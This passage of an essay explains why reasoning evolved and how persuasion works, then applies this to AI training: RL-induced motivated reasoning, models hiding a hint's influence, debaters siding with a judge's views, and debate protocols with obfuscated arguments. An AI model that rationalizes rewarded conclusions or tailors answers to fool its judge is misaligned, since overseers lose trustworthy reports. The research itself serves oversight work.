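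Mercier and Sperber reply that these participants already had an opinion and were mostly producing arguments to defend it, rather than trying to form one. Mercier similarly explains cases in which an argument backfires and strengthens the view it was meant to change. He says people first evaluate the argument fairly and then think of objections, which nobody is there to answer. But this reply could excuse almost any unfair verdict. Mercier himself lists as an open question whether prior beliefs or trust in the source already bias the first evaluation.

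There is more direct evidence of fairness. Richard Petty and John Cacioppo gave students arguments for introducing a comprehensive exam in their final year. Some heard strong arguments, such as that graduate schools preferred applicants who had passed one. Others heard weak ones, such as a graduate student's complaint that undergraduates should have to take such exams because graduate students did. Students whom the exam would affect were much more influenced by the strong arguments than by the weak ones. On problems like the bat and ball, people who were very confident in a wrong answer are as likely as people who were unsure to change their minds when they see an argument for the right one. Mercier and Sperber also report preliminary results in which distrust of a source did not seem to affect how people rated its arguments.

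Listeners therefore seem fairest when an argument is conclusive or when they need to get the answer right, and least fair when they have a side to defend. For a speaker who wants acceptance, it doesn't matter whether listeners evaluate a good argument unfairly or raise unfair objections afterward, because they reject the argument in both cases.

### Choosing and justifying

Some of the best support for the prediction about private decisions comes from consumer research. Itamar Simonson asked people to choose between a cheap beer and a better, more expensive one, and both were popular. When he added a third beer that cost more than the second but was no better, more people chose the second. The third beer gave them an easy reason to do so, because the second was now clearly a better deal than something else on offer. The effect was stronger when people had to justify their choices, and choices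 of this kind matched their previously stated preferences less well.

People also tend to turn down an option when a good reason for taking it is hard to find. Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir asked people to imagine that they had just taken a bet with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, and offered them a second round. Most accepted if they knew they had won the first, since they could afford to lose, and most also accepted if they knew they had lost, since they might win the money back. When they didn't know the result, most refused. According to Mercier and Sperber, neither reason was then available, even though most people would have accepted whatever the result.

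Mercier and Sperber later gave this side of the theory more weight. In their 2017 book *The Enigma of Reason*, they propose that reasoning also serves to justify ourselves to others. When people give reasons for what they have done, they protect their reputations and let others know what to expect of them. Mercier and Sperber think these reasons usually aren't the real causes of the action, and that people choose them for how well they justify it. Language models showed a similar gap between stated reasons and real causes when they followed a hint but wrote down other reasons for their answers.

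Dogramaci (2020), in *What is the Function of Reasoning?*, finds this part of the theory hard to understand, because it is unclear how the reasons people give can help anyone decide whom to trust if those reasons are often made up. One possible answer is that a justification commits the speaker to a rule. A hunter who takes the largest share "because I carried the meat home" may be hiding greed, but the others can hold him to the rule tomorrow, when somebody else carries the meat. They can check whether he follows the rule much more easily than they can check his motives. He is therefore under pressure to give reasons that others find acceptable and that he can live up to, which is a weaker demand than giving true ones.

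### What a speaker gains by being believed

Dogramaci's main objection is to the theory's explanation of myside bias. It would obviously be useful to make other people believe whatever suits you, but myside bias helps you persuade them of what you already believe. That belief may be false, or it may be true and better kept secret. For example, if you tell others where to find food, they may help you gather it or leave you with less.

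Dogramaci goes through the possible cases. If two people have the same evidence and disagree, the speaker is as likely as the listener to have misread it, so pushing the speaker's view gains nothing on average. If the speaker knows that she has better evidence, she can share it and doesn't need a biased search for reasons. If she has better evidence without knowing it, arguing for her view may help, but a habit of arguing will lead her to push her view just as hard when her evidence is worse.

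Mercier replied, after reading a draft, that it may be best for both people to start by assuming they are right and let objective listeners sort the true beliefs from the false. Mercier and Sperber's book makes a related point with two engineers, Ella and Dick, choosing a bridge design. Each could research the advantages and drawbacks of both designs. But if Ella argues for a suspension bridge and Dick for a cantilever, each has to find only half as many arguments, and together they still find the same ones. Dogramaci answers that this choice is unusual because the reasons for and against most everyday choices are easy to find, and that when we miss them, the cause is usually myside bias.

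The objection is much weaker when people need to act together. Wald and Smith, in *Collectivized Intellectualism*, illustrate the argumentative theory with Jim, who has found more food than he can harvest alone and needs Sally's help. Jim gains if Sally shares his belief, because she will then act on it with him. If he had found only enough for one, he would want her to believe something else, and reasons for his own belief would be useless to him. Mercier and Sperber's explanation of myside bias therefore works best if our ancestors argued mostly about joint plans. It would also work if speakers tended to first convince themselves of whatever they wanted others to believe, but that is closer to the cynical view of reasoning.

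### Reasoning as a pack hunt

Wald and Smith accept much of the evidence but offer a rival theory. They agree with the classical view that reasoning evolved to give people more accurate beliefs and better decisions, but they think it evolved to do so in groups. They compare it to wolves hunting in a pack. Each wolf joins the pack because it eats better that way, and its abilities suit hunting with others, even if that makes it a poorer hunter on its own.

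Members of a group can help each other reason by dividing up the search for arguments, as Ella and Dick do, and by catching each other's mistakes. If each step in a ten-step chain of reasoning is 95 per cent reliable, the whole chain has about a 60 per cent chance of holding. A listener who corrects half of the mistakes raises that chance to about 78 per cent. If the group starts with several views, a moderate myside bias is useful because it makes each person build the best case for their own.

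Since both theories predict the same behaviour in modern experiments, Wald and Smith turn to the distant past. Early humans probably lived in groups of a few hundred at most, where people knew one another and could punish liars by refusing to work with them again. They would rarely have needed to persuade somebody who had no way to judge their honesty. They constantly had to decide where to look for food or when to move camp, and they tended to make these decisions together.

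This argument assumes that listeners doubt speakers mainly because they might be lying. But people also doubt friends who might be mistaken. Sarah has no reason to think Martin is lying about the subway, but she still wants to know why she should change trains. Hunters who had always trusted each other would also have wanted reasons whenever they disagreed about where the wildebeest had gone. If we count honest mistakes, the occasions for persuasion and for group decisions were largely the same, so we can't tell from their frequency which function came first.

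The theories still differ about what rewards the speaker. Wald and Smith think the speaker benefits when the group reaches an accurate conclusion, even if somebody else's view wins, while Mercier and Sperber think the benefit comes when listeners accept the speaker's own view. Evans (2011), in *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, allows that reasoning may have evolved primarily for argument, but thinks people later used it for reflective thinking and important decisions. If he is right, the origins of reasoning would explain its biases without limiting what it can now achieve.

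### What listeners' standards select

In the argumentative theory, Jim doesn't need to care whether his argument is sound, as long as Sally accepts it. Sally has good reason to care, because she may waste a day if it isn't. If listeners like her accept only good arguments, selection favours speakers who can produce them. Truth is a by-product of the listeners' standards, so listeners with lower standards would select for a different kind of speaker.

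The selective laziness experiment gives a rough idea of how much those standards matter. Suppose a speaker earns one point each time an audience accepts an answer. If the audience judges as the participants judged arguments they believed were a stranger's, right answers earn 0.57 points on average and wrong ones 0.31, a difference of 0.26. If the audience is as easily satisfied as the participants were with their own arguments, right answers earn no more than wrong ones. Even 0.26 may be too high, because the participants wrote their arguments only to explain an answer. A speaker who could practise on the same audience thousands of times might learn to get more wrong answers accepted.

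Human listeners have a reason to keep their standards high, because accepting a bad argument may have consequences for them, such as getting on the wrong train. A judge in AI training faces no such consequences unless its developers penalise it for its mistakes. Speakers also have little reason to exceed whatever standard their audience applies. Mercier and Sperber say of people that there is no point in looking for better arguments if the ones that come easily are enough to persuade.

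## The view that reasoning serves the speaker's interests

The argumentative theory relies on listeners to keep speakers honest. But when listeners get better at spotting lies, a speaker can learn to lie better instead of telling the truth more often, and one way to lie better is to believe the lie himself. The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers suggested this in 1976, in his foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*. Trivers reasoned that if deceit is common among animals, selection will favour those that can spot it, which will in turn favour deceivers who are unaware of some of their own motives and so don't give themselves away.

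### Fooling oneself first

Trivers, in *The Elements of a Scientific Theory of Self-Deception*, defines self-deception as "the active misrepresentation of reality to the conscious mind". Von Hippel and Trivers (2011), in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, describe how it could help a deceiver. People who know they are lying may show it, have to make a mental effort to keep the lie and the truth apart, and, if caught, can expect harsher treatment than someone who made an honest mistake. Self-deception also lets people show more confidence than they have earned, which brings social advantages even when they have no particular lie to hide.

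Dogramaci's objection to the argumentative theory is that it would be more useful to persuade others of whatever suits you than of what you already believe. If people tend to believe whatever suits them, that would answer the objection, because the two would be the same.

But believing one's own lies can harm the liar. Suppose Jim has found only enough food for himself and wants Sally to think there is none. If he convinces himself that there is none, he will sound sincere when he tells her, but he will also go hungry because he no longer believes there is food to eat.

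The psychologist Steven Pinker admires Trivers's idea but thinks other psychologists apply it too freely. Pinker (2011) argues in *Representations and Decision Rules in the Theory of Self-Deception* that a person who deceives himself must have two records of the facts, one false and one accurate, and that the part of the mind with the accurate record must control what the other part learns. A person with only a false record is mistaken, not self-deceived. With both records, Jim could sincerely tell Sally that there was no food and still find his way back to the food.

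Pinker also argues that self-deception is useful only when there is somebody else to fool. Psychologists often claim that people overrate their chances because optimism motivates them. Pinker replies that people could be readier to take risks while keeping an accurate estimate of their chances, which they could still use for other decisions. McKay and Efferson made a similar argument about the walker who jumps back from a stick.

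Scientific American's *Living a Lie* describes an experiment that did include an audience. Smith, Trivers and von Hippel paid people to present a man called Mark as either good or bad. The participants gathered information about him in a one-sided way, convinced themselves, and then convinced others, which is the sequence Trivers had proposed. It is hard to tell how much convincing themselves helped them convince others, because someone who has collected mostly flattering facts about Mark will think well of him and also have more to say in his favour.

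Van Leeuwen, in *Spandrels of Self-Deception*, argues that self-deception is a by-product of other features of the mind. If so, it did not evolve to help people persuade others. Cushman (2019), in *Rationalization is rational*, looks at people who act first, then make up beliefs and desires that would have made the act sensible, and finally adopt them. He suggests that this passes information between different kinds of mental process. For example, a woman who avoids a path out of habit may conclude that it must be dangerous. If her habit came from bad experiences there, her invented reason may well be true, and she can now use it to plan a journey.

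### Audiences that want justifications

So far the listener has been a potential victim, who would reject the speaker's claim if she knew better. In *The marketplace of rationalizations* (2022), the philosopher Daniel Williams describes listeners who want the speaker to succeed. He starts by observing that people care about their beliefs for reasons other than accuracy. An addict may deny having a problem because admitting it would mean having to stop. Other beliefs are attractive because they show loyalty to a group.

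People can't simply choose to believe whatever they would like to. No amount of money could make someone believe that two and two make five. Williams argues that people must first find reasons for the belief that seem real to them, which he calls the rationalization constraint. As evidence, he notes that people overrate themselves less on traits that have clear criteria, and that they give up even cherished opinions when the evidence against them becomes overwhelming. But the reasons don't have to be good. Someone who has already settled on a conclusion needs to check the arguments for it only superficially.

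When many people want to believe the same thing, others can earn money, attention or status by supplying reasons for it. Williams's main example is political media. A voter who wants to believe that her party ran the economy well will reward a commentator who gives her reasons to think it did, and commentators compete to do this best.

In the argumentative theory, Sally examines Jim's argument carefully because a bad one may waste her day. The voter has no such reason to be careful, because her opinion about the economy will hardly affect it and she loses very little if she is wrong. But giving up that opinion might upset her or annoy her friends.

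Suppose an audience accepts arguments at the following rates.

| | Sound argument | Unsound argument |
|---|---|---|
| For what the audience wants to believe | 90% | 80% |
| Against what the audience wants to believe | 30% | 10% |

The audience accepts sound arguments more often than unsound ones on both sides. But a commentator who earns a point per acceptance averages 0.8 points for an unsound argument on the popular side and only 0.3 for a sound one on the unpopular side. He therefore gains much more from learning what his audience wants than from learning what is true.

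Williams calls his article speculative and says that several of its claims need more research. The market he describes is most likely to mislead people about matters on which they have strong preferences and little to lose by being wrong. The same voter will want an honest opinion from her mechanic, because her brakes may fail if he is wrong. And when a popular belief is true, people who compete to justify it may find good reasons for it.

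Williams thinks the rationalization constraint may exist because people need to be able to defend their beliefs in argument, an idea he takes from Mercier and Sperber. If so, people may justify beliefs to themselves with an ability that evolved for convincing others, and they can also get justifications from somebody else.

### Debaters who persuade themselves

People usually argue for what they already believe, which makes it hard to tell whether arguing changes their beliefs. Debating competitions avoid this problem because the organisers assign sides at random. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments, covering 19 motions. The debaters learned the motion and their side, had 15 minutes to prepare without research, and then argued for about an hour.

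Just before the speeches, Schwardmann and colleagues asked the debaters how likely certain factual statements were to be true. Each statement, if true, would help one side. For a motion regretting that the EU had introduced freedom of movement, debaters estimated the chance that more than 35 per cent of British respondents to a 2018 survey thought the Schengen Area, Europe's passport-free zone, had more disadvantages than advantages for the UK. More accurate estimates gave debaters a better chance of winning a cash prize.

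In a survey at the start of the tournament, before anyone knew the motions, the two sides' average estimates were the same. After 15 minutes of preparation, debaters thought statements that helped their own side were more likely to be true, and the gap between the two sides was about 7 percentage points. After the debate it was about 5 points, a drop small enough to be due to chance. The next day, at the two online tournaments, about 80 per cent of the post-debate gap remained.

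The debaters also estimated the chance that their side would win most of the debates on the same motion in other rooms. At the online tournaments, the gap in these estimates was about 7 points before the debate and 8 afterwards. The researchers also let the debaters divide money between charities, one of which supported a cause related to the motion. Their choices showed little effect before the debate and a small one after it.

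These shifts were modest. Averaged over the three measures, they were about a fifth as large as those in earlier laboratory studies, some of which may have used topics especially likely to produce a shift. Still, before the debate, factual beliefs differed more between debaters on opposite sides than between debaters whose politics favoured opposite sides, where the gap was 4.6 points.

The effect persisted after debaters heard the other side. At the online tournaments, the number of arguments they could list for the opposing side rose from 2.8 to 3.5 during the debate, so they had been listening. The gap linked to their politics shrank from 4.6 points to 1.4, perhaps because many had just argued against their own political views. Debaters seem to have been open to new arguments on everything except the position they had to defend.

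The gap in factual beliefs was about 4 points among debaters with more than the median years of debating, compared with 10 among the rest, but the more experienced debaters were just as overconfident about their side's chances. Raising the prize for accuracy from 5 to 50 euros made no clear difference. The tournaments' adjudicators, most of them experienced debaters, predicted the effect quite well, so awareness of the bias evidently isn't enough to prevent it.

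### Whether believing it helps

If self-deception evolved because it helps people persuade, as von Hippel and Trivers argue, debaters who believe in their side should also do better. Schwardmann and colleagues could test this fairly cleanly, because some debaters happened to draw a side they already favoured. Adjudicators gave these debaters slightly higher scores, but the result was too weak to be conclusive. They may also have done better because they knew more facts that helped their case.

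Mercier and Sperber offer the main alternative explanation, that debaters persuade themselves by accident. While preparing, debaters look for arguments for their own side, find more of them, and forget that their search was one-sided. On average, debaters did list almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that this imbalance accounts for 44 per cent of the shift in confidence but only 14 per cent of the shift in factual beliefs. That leaves a lot unexplained, although counting arguments is a crude way to measure what debaters were thinking about.

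In an earlier laboratory experiment with 688 people, Schwardmann and van der Weele found that people who knew they would have to convince others that they had done well on an intelligence test became more confident that they had, by about 6 percentage points on average. Trivers's theory predicts this, but so does the by-product account if people began to rehearse their case as soon as they heard about the task.

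Having to persuade others made people's own beliefs less accurate. Selection may have favoured this inaccuracy or merely failed to remove it.

### Models that justify what they were rewarded for choosing

In AI models, researchers can set the conclusion themselves and watch the reasoning change. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) used RL to give a small language model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, fixed preferences. In the risk task, the model advised on a choice between a safe option with a middling result and a gamble that might turn out better or worse. In the delay task, the choice was between a reward now and a larger one later. They trained four versions of the model, one to favour each option.

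For each problem, the model wrote 16 answers, each with some reasoning and a recommendation. An answer scored 1 if it recommended the favoured option and 0 if it didn't, with a small penalty for the wrong format. The content of the reasoning didn't affect the score. The researchers trained the model towards the highest-scoring answer and away from the lowest-scoring one, and went through the whole set of problems ten times.

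They then gave each version new problems, along with a list of principles that required the opposite choice. As training went on, the models followed these principles less and less, and their written reasoning increasingly justified the option that had earned reward. In one case, the principles required choosing the greatest long-term benefit, but the model chose the immediate reward and wrote, "I may not even need it in a year". One version made excuses for caution and another for taking risks, so this can't have happened just because one option was easier to defend.

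A larger model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rated the reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). To check these ratings, one of the researchers scored 50 examples from a late stage of training on the delay task. The researcher and the model gave the same score in 27 cases and were within one point in 46. With the scores grouped into 1–2 and 3–5, their agreement was 0.80, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. This is good agreement, but the check covered only one of the tasks, and the human rater was part of the team.

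Motivated reasoning rose partly because disobedience rose, since a model that follows the principles has no violation to justify. But the disobedient models tended to reinterpret the principles as supporting the trained choice, even though they could have ignored the principles openly or written that they were rejecting them.

The instructions may have encouraged this, since they asked the model what it thought the right answer was before it worked through the principles. When Howe and Carroll told the models just to follow the principles, the models obeyed more often, although obedience still declined during training in most cases. Howe and Carroll ran each experiment only once and studied only one small model.

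The comparison is between earlier and later stages of the same model, so human writing can't fully explain the change. The model had probably learned how to make excuses from human text, but RL determined which conclusion it made excuses for. RL did this without rewarding any answer for convincing a reader, which fits the by-product account better than Trivers's. A model can develop motivated reasoning simply because training fixes its conclusion and something else requires it to give reasons.

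Reasoning of this kind can still mislead a weak reader, such as a small model that checks a larger one's work. Howe and Carroll point out that this can happen even when the reasoning accurately records how the model reached its answer. The reasoning itself leans towards one conclusion, so it can mislead without leaving anything out, unlike the reasoning in Chen and colleagues' experiments with hints.

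### Signs of the answer before the reasoning begins

If a model reaches its conclusion before it reasons, there may be signs of that conclusion inside the model before it writes a word. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, looked for such signs in three small models from different companies. They gave each model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. The hint was an expert's supposed opinion, an answer the model had supposedly given earlier, or a label in the formatting that marked one option as correct. They counted the model's reasoning as motivated if the hint made it switch to the suggested option, and they left out cases in which it mentioned the hint.

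They then trained a separate program, called a probe, to predict these cases from the numbers the model had computed internally just before it began to write its reasoning. Given one motivated case and one other case at random, the probe would pick out the motivated one 65 to 82 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the type of question or hint, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In a narrower test, which included only answers that matched the hint, the probe did about as well as a language model given all of the finished reasoning. A probe applied after the reasoning did better than the language model.

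This shows that the outcome is partly predictable in advance, but it doesn't prove that the model has already chosen its answer. A model is more likely to follow a hint when it finds a question hard, so the probe may be detecting difficulty. In line with this, the models resisted hints most often on algebra problems and gave in more often on common-sense questions, where the right answer is less clear. Mirtaheri and Belkin say they don't yet know which features their probes rely on.

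They also tracked the hint through one model's reasoning. In one set of questions, a probe could identify the suggested option 99 per cent of the time at the start of the reasoning and 95 per cent near the end, but did hardly better than chance in the middle. The hint seems to become important again as the model reaches its answer, even though the written reasoning never mentions it.

### Assigned sides and chosen sides

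Anyone who trains models to argue has to decide whether to assign them sides or let them choose. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested both arrangements with four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They began with 300 questions of opinion, most of them moral dilemmas, and asked each model for its view several times in different words. They kept the 145 questions that every model answered consistently and treated those answers as the models' beliefs. They acknowledge that this is a fairly weak test of belief.

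When the models could choose a side and had no information about the judge, they nearly always chose the side that matched their earlier answers. When the researchers described a judge who was likely to hold the opposite view, the models often switched to the judge's side, whether the task was to debate an opponent or to argue alone.

Carro and colleagues also had each model argue both sides of every question before another model told to be objective. All four models won more often when they argued for what they "believed". The researchers take this as support for a central assumption of debate training, that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.

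Debaters who argued for what they believed may have won simply because the judge already agreed with them, not because belief made them more convincing. One of the questions was whether a personal trainer should claim to have more certifications than he has. Almost any model will say no, and almost any judge will agree, so the side a debater believes in is also easier to defend. When both debaters wrote their arguments at the same time, the judge chose the same side of a given question about 85 per cent of the time, no matter which models were arguing.

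This could also explain why another model, GPT-5-chat, rated arguments that went against the debater's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported. It compared the arguments individually, without knowing who believed what. A debater with the harder side may need to produce more evidence and may still lose.

A model gains more from knowing the truth when it can choose which answer to defend than when the answer is assigned at random. Suppose a judge accepts 80 per cent of right answers and 30 per cent of wrong ones, and a model that argues alone earns a point per acceptance. If a coin toss decides which answer the model must defend, it earns 0.55 points on average, however well it can tell right answers from wrong ones. It can increase its reward only by arguing better. Knowing the facts may help with that, but so will any trick that works on the judge. If the model can choose its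 answer, it earns 0.8 points on average by always choosing the right one.

Random assignment guarantees a case for each side and lets researchers see how much less successful the same model is when it defends a wrong answer. It should also be less likely to produce the fixed biases that Howe and Carroll created, because the model has to argue for each kind of conclusion about equally often.

Letting models choose their answers works only if the judge's opinions don't decide the choice. If the judge accepts 90 per cent of the answers it already favours and 20 per cent of the others, a model does best by finding out what the judge thinks. Developers can ask for the model's answer before telling it anything about the judge, and Carro and colleagues' results suggest that this would help. But a model that trains with the same judge for thousands of rounds can learn the judge's opinions from the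 rewards alone.

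## The view that competition makes true claims win

A judge who doesn't know the right answer seems easy to exploit for a speaker who has learned the judge's habits. The fourth view relies on a rival to guard against this, because the rival gains by exposing the speaker's errors. Adversarial trials and freedom of the press rest partly on the same hope. Economists have worked out when this hope is justified, assuming everyone is perfectly rational, and computer scientists have studied the case where the speakers are far more capable than the judge.

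### One persuader and a rational judge

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, begin with a prosecutor who has no opponent. The judge knows that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty, and she convicts if she thinks the chance of guilt is at least one half. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He decides which forensic tests to order and whom to subpoena, but he must by law report the full result, and the judge knows which investigation he chose.

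Without any investigation, the judge acquits everyone. A perfect investigation leads her to convict the 30 per cent who are guilty. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60 out of 100 defendants, 30 of whom are innocent.

| | Points to guilt | Points to innocence |
|---|---|---|
| 30 guilty | 30 | 0 |
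| 70 innocent | 30 | 40 |

The judge convicts all 60 people in the first column because half of them are guilty, which just meets her standard. She always gets the odds right, and she knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to win convictions. Yet she decides only 70 of the 100 cases correctly, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone without hearing evidence.

The prosecutor exploits the judge's threshold for conviction. Evidence can't change a rational judge's average belief, and 60 defendants at 50 per cent and 40 at zero still average 30 per cent. But the judge convicts at 50 per cent just as she would at 100, so the prosecutor can mix innocent people in with the guilty until the evidence is barely strong enough. If he earned the judge's estimated probability of guilt instead of a point per conviction, he would average 0.3 whether the investigation was misleading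 or informative, so he would have no reason to prefer either.

This judge accepts every true accusation and 43 per cent of false ones, so her discrimination, the difference between the two rates, is 57 percentage points. To succeed, the prosecutor needs to know her threshold, but he doesn't need an opinion about who is guilty.

### Cheap talk and proof

The prosecutor can't lie about his results, but most speakers can. Economists call a message "cheap talk" if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and the listener can't check it. If the prosecutor could only assert that defendants were guilty, he would say so every time, and the judge would ignore him.

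Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that some information gets through when the speaker's and listener's interests partly overlap. Suppose Jim has found enough berries to fill between 0 and 100 baskets, with every amount equally likely. Sally wants to bring exactly the right number of baskets, but Jim wants her to bring ten too many. If she believed any exact figure he gave, he would add ten to it. The most he can credibly tell her is whether there are more or fewer than 30 basketfuls, and she then brings 65 baskets or 15. If there are exactly 30, Jim would like her to bring 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. If there are fewer, he prefers that she bring 15, and if there are more, 65, so he has no reason to lie.

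Speakers who can prove their claims have much less room to mislead. Suppose a seller has a certificate rating his goods from one to five stars and can choose whether to show it. If nobody showed a certificate, buyers would expect three stars, so sellers with four or five would show theirs. Buyers would then expect two stars from a seller who didn't show one, so those with three would show theirs too. Sellers with two would follow, and only the worst sellers would have no reason to show theirs. Paul Milgrom published an argument of this kind in 1981. It requires buyers to know that the seller has a certificate, because if some sellers don't have one, bad sellers can pretend to be among them.

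The prosecutor escapes this pressure because he decides what evidence exists. He hides nothing, but he never orders the test that would show whether the defendant is guilty.

### When a rival brings out the facts

A defence lawyer could order that test. She would gain by clearing the 30 innocent people among the 60, and the prosecutor could not stop her. The judge would then be right every time without becoming any more perceptive. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) summarises a general condition that Milgrom and John Roberts gave in 1986. If speakers can prove their claims and, whatever the facts are, at least one speaker wants them known, the facts come out in the only equilibrium, meaning the only set of strategies from which nobody can gain by changing their own strategy alone.

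But competition can also suppress information. Gentzkow and Kamenica describe two companies, each with a drug that works well for 20 per cent of customers. Half of all customers buy whichever drug seems better, and the other half buy only if a drug is more likely than not to work well for them. Each company can reveal which customers its drug suits. If neither does, each sells to 25 per cent of the market. If both do, each sells to 34 per cent. If only one does, it sells to 20 per cent and its rival sells to 40 per cent, because customers who learn that the first drug won't suit them buy the other one. Each company therefore does better by staying silent, whatever the other does.

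If each company could also test its rival's drug, full disclosure would be an equilibrium. Gentzkow and Kamenica prove that competition is guaranteed to reveal at least as much as collusion, whatever the speakers want, only if each speaker alone can reveal as much as all of them together.

Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016) show in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* that opposed interests don't guarantee that the facts come out. If the prosecutor's payoff were the judge's estimated probability of guilt, and the defence lawyer lost the same amount, neither could expect to gain by revealing more, and the judge might learn nothing. The threshold for conviction lets a lone prosecutor mislead her, but it also gives his opponent a reason to reveal the truth. Ravindran and Cui (2020) find in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* that most pairs of directly opposed persuaders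 reveal everything, even if each can run only experiments independent of the other's. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Competition in Persuasion*, Wu and Ye found that two competing persuaders revealed more in total than one.

These models assume that the listener can take in all the evidence without effort, so nobody can hide an inconvenient fact among many useless ones. This assumption is optimistic for a jury, and even more so for a person judging an AI model that can write faster than anyone can read.

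### Debate between AI models

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training models through debate when the judge can't follow the whole argument. Two models each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a person decides which one gave the most true and useful information. Both may give the same answer, so the rules don't force either model to defend a falsehood. Irving and colleagues base the proposal on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

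In their example, someone asks where to go on holiday. One model answers Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second responds that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them can't change the judge's mind again. The judge hears only the line of argument that both models treated as decisive, which leaves out most of the arguments for either place.

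The judge can't directly verify most of these statements when the models make them. But a debater can keep challenging its opponent's claims until they reach one that the judge can check. This process is meant to give the judge some of the assurance that a proof would.

Irving and colleagues use complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, to estimate how much debate could achieve. They replace the judge with an algorithm whose running time grows only moderately (as a polynomial) with the length of the question. With help from a single model, this judge can decide problems in the class NP, whose solutions are easy to check once supplied, like a completed sudoku. With two models, one proposes an answer and the other criticizes it. The proposer wins a short debate if it can make a statement that the judge will accept whatever the critic replies. To win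 a longer debate, it needs a suitable statement at every turn, whatever the critic has replied so far. If the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, perfect play lets the judge decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if it takes an astronomical amount of time. These include perfect play in a game of Go with a limited number of moves, and computer scientists believe that many of them are far harder than anything in NP.

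For example, suppose the proposer in such a debate claims there are seven prime numbers from 0 to 15, when there are six. The proposer must say how many are in each half of the range, and the critic chooses which half to examine next.

| Range | Claimed | True | Claim for lower half | Claim for upper half | Critic chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 12–15 |
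| 12–15 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 15 |

The judge only has to check that each pair of claims adds up and that 15 is 3 times 5. Because the total is false, the proposer must make a false claim about at least one half every time, while a proposer who had said six would never have had to make one. A range of a billion numbers would take only about 30 rounds.

The theorem assumes that the judge gets the last step right. Irving and colleagues worry that people may reject a true premise that conflicts with what they already believe, even when both models accept it. It also assumes that the models have unlimited computing power. To choose the right half of a very large range, the critic has to know how many primes are in it, which may be as hard as answering the original question.

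### Flaws that neither side can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates they had run with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument that both sides knew was wrong but in which neither could find the mistake. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Quick tests show that it isn't prime, but no published method can find its factors in a feasible time. Suppose the proposer claims that the number is prime because it has no prime factor below some number *X* and none above it. The critic knows that at least one of these two claims is false but can't tell which. If the critic guesses one, the proposer splits that claim's range in two and makes the same claim about each half.

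The critic can object that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest critic can say the same about a sound argument. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and a single error would ruin it. A judge who checks 50 steps at random has only a 5 per cent chance of finding the error, so a bad argument usually looks the same to the judge as a good one. If the conclusion could be false only when at least 100 steps were wrong, 50 random checks would find a mistake in a bad argument more than 99 per cent of the time.

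Barnes and Christiano don't think the RSA example would fool a judge in practice, because the critic could explain that finding factors is much harder than testing whether a number is prime. But they found that debaters could construct less obvious examples for all the physics questions in their study. The debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that this subclaim supports the answer, then defends the subclaim in the same way. Honest arguments can also be long and fragile. An expert may know the answer from experience and still need dozens of unfamiliar steps to prove it to a layperson.

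The critic could respond by testing whether the proposer could know what it claims to know. For a claim about a number's factors, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests that the critic could multiply two secret primes and ask a fresh copy of the proposer about the factors of the result. If the copy can't answer, the proposer probably couldn't have checked the original number either. But the critic needs a similar problem whose answer it already knows, and such problems are hard to construct in some domains.

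### Writing out every step

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, avoid obfuscation by requiring the proposer to give its whole argument at the start. In the basic version of their protocol, the proposer writes the argument in steps small enough for a person to judge. The critic points to one step that it says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The proposer wins if the step is right; otherwise the critic wins.

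The critic can check each step itself, so it is no longer left with only a vague suspicion. The protocol is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the judge and the honest debater. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is. The honest debater needs only slightly more computation than carrying out the argument would take, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

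People don't always agree, so another version uses probabilities. Suppose the proposer is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out a study because it estimates a 75 per cent chance that a person would find a clear flaw in it. If the critic challenges this estimate, a number of people judge the study, and the proposer wins if the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to 75 per cent. This version works efficiently only if small errors in the individual estimates can't add up to a large error in the conclusion. If an error of one percentage point in every estimate could move the conclusion by up to *K* points, the number of human judgements needed grows with *K*².

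Having a competing prover seems important to these results. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the best-known theorems about checking a single powerful prover fail when the check depends on human judgement that nobody can write as a formula. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) has since extended some single-prover methods to such problems.

The main drawback of writing everything out is length. A model may have learned a shortcut that answers a question in 1,000 steps of its own, while an argument a person could follow takes a million. A coding model would have to explain every part of its program in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. Letting the critic choose which parts to have explained in detail would save most of that work, but it would also bring back obfuscated arguments.

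### Putting odds on the subclaims

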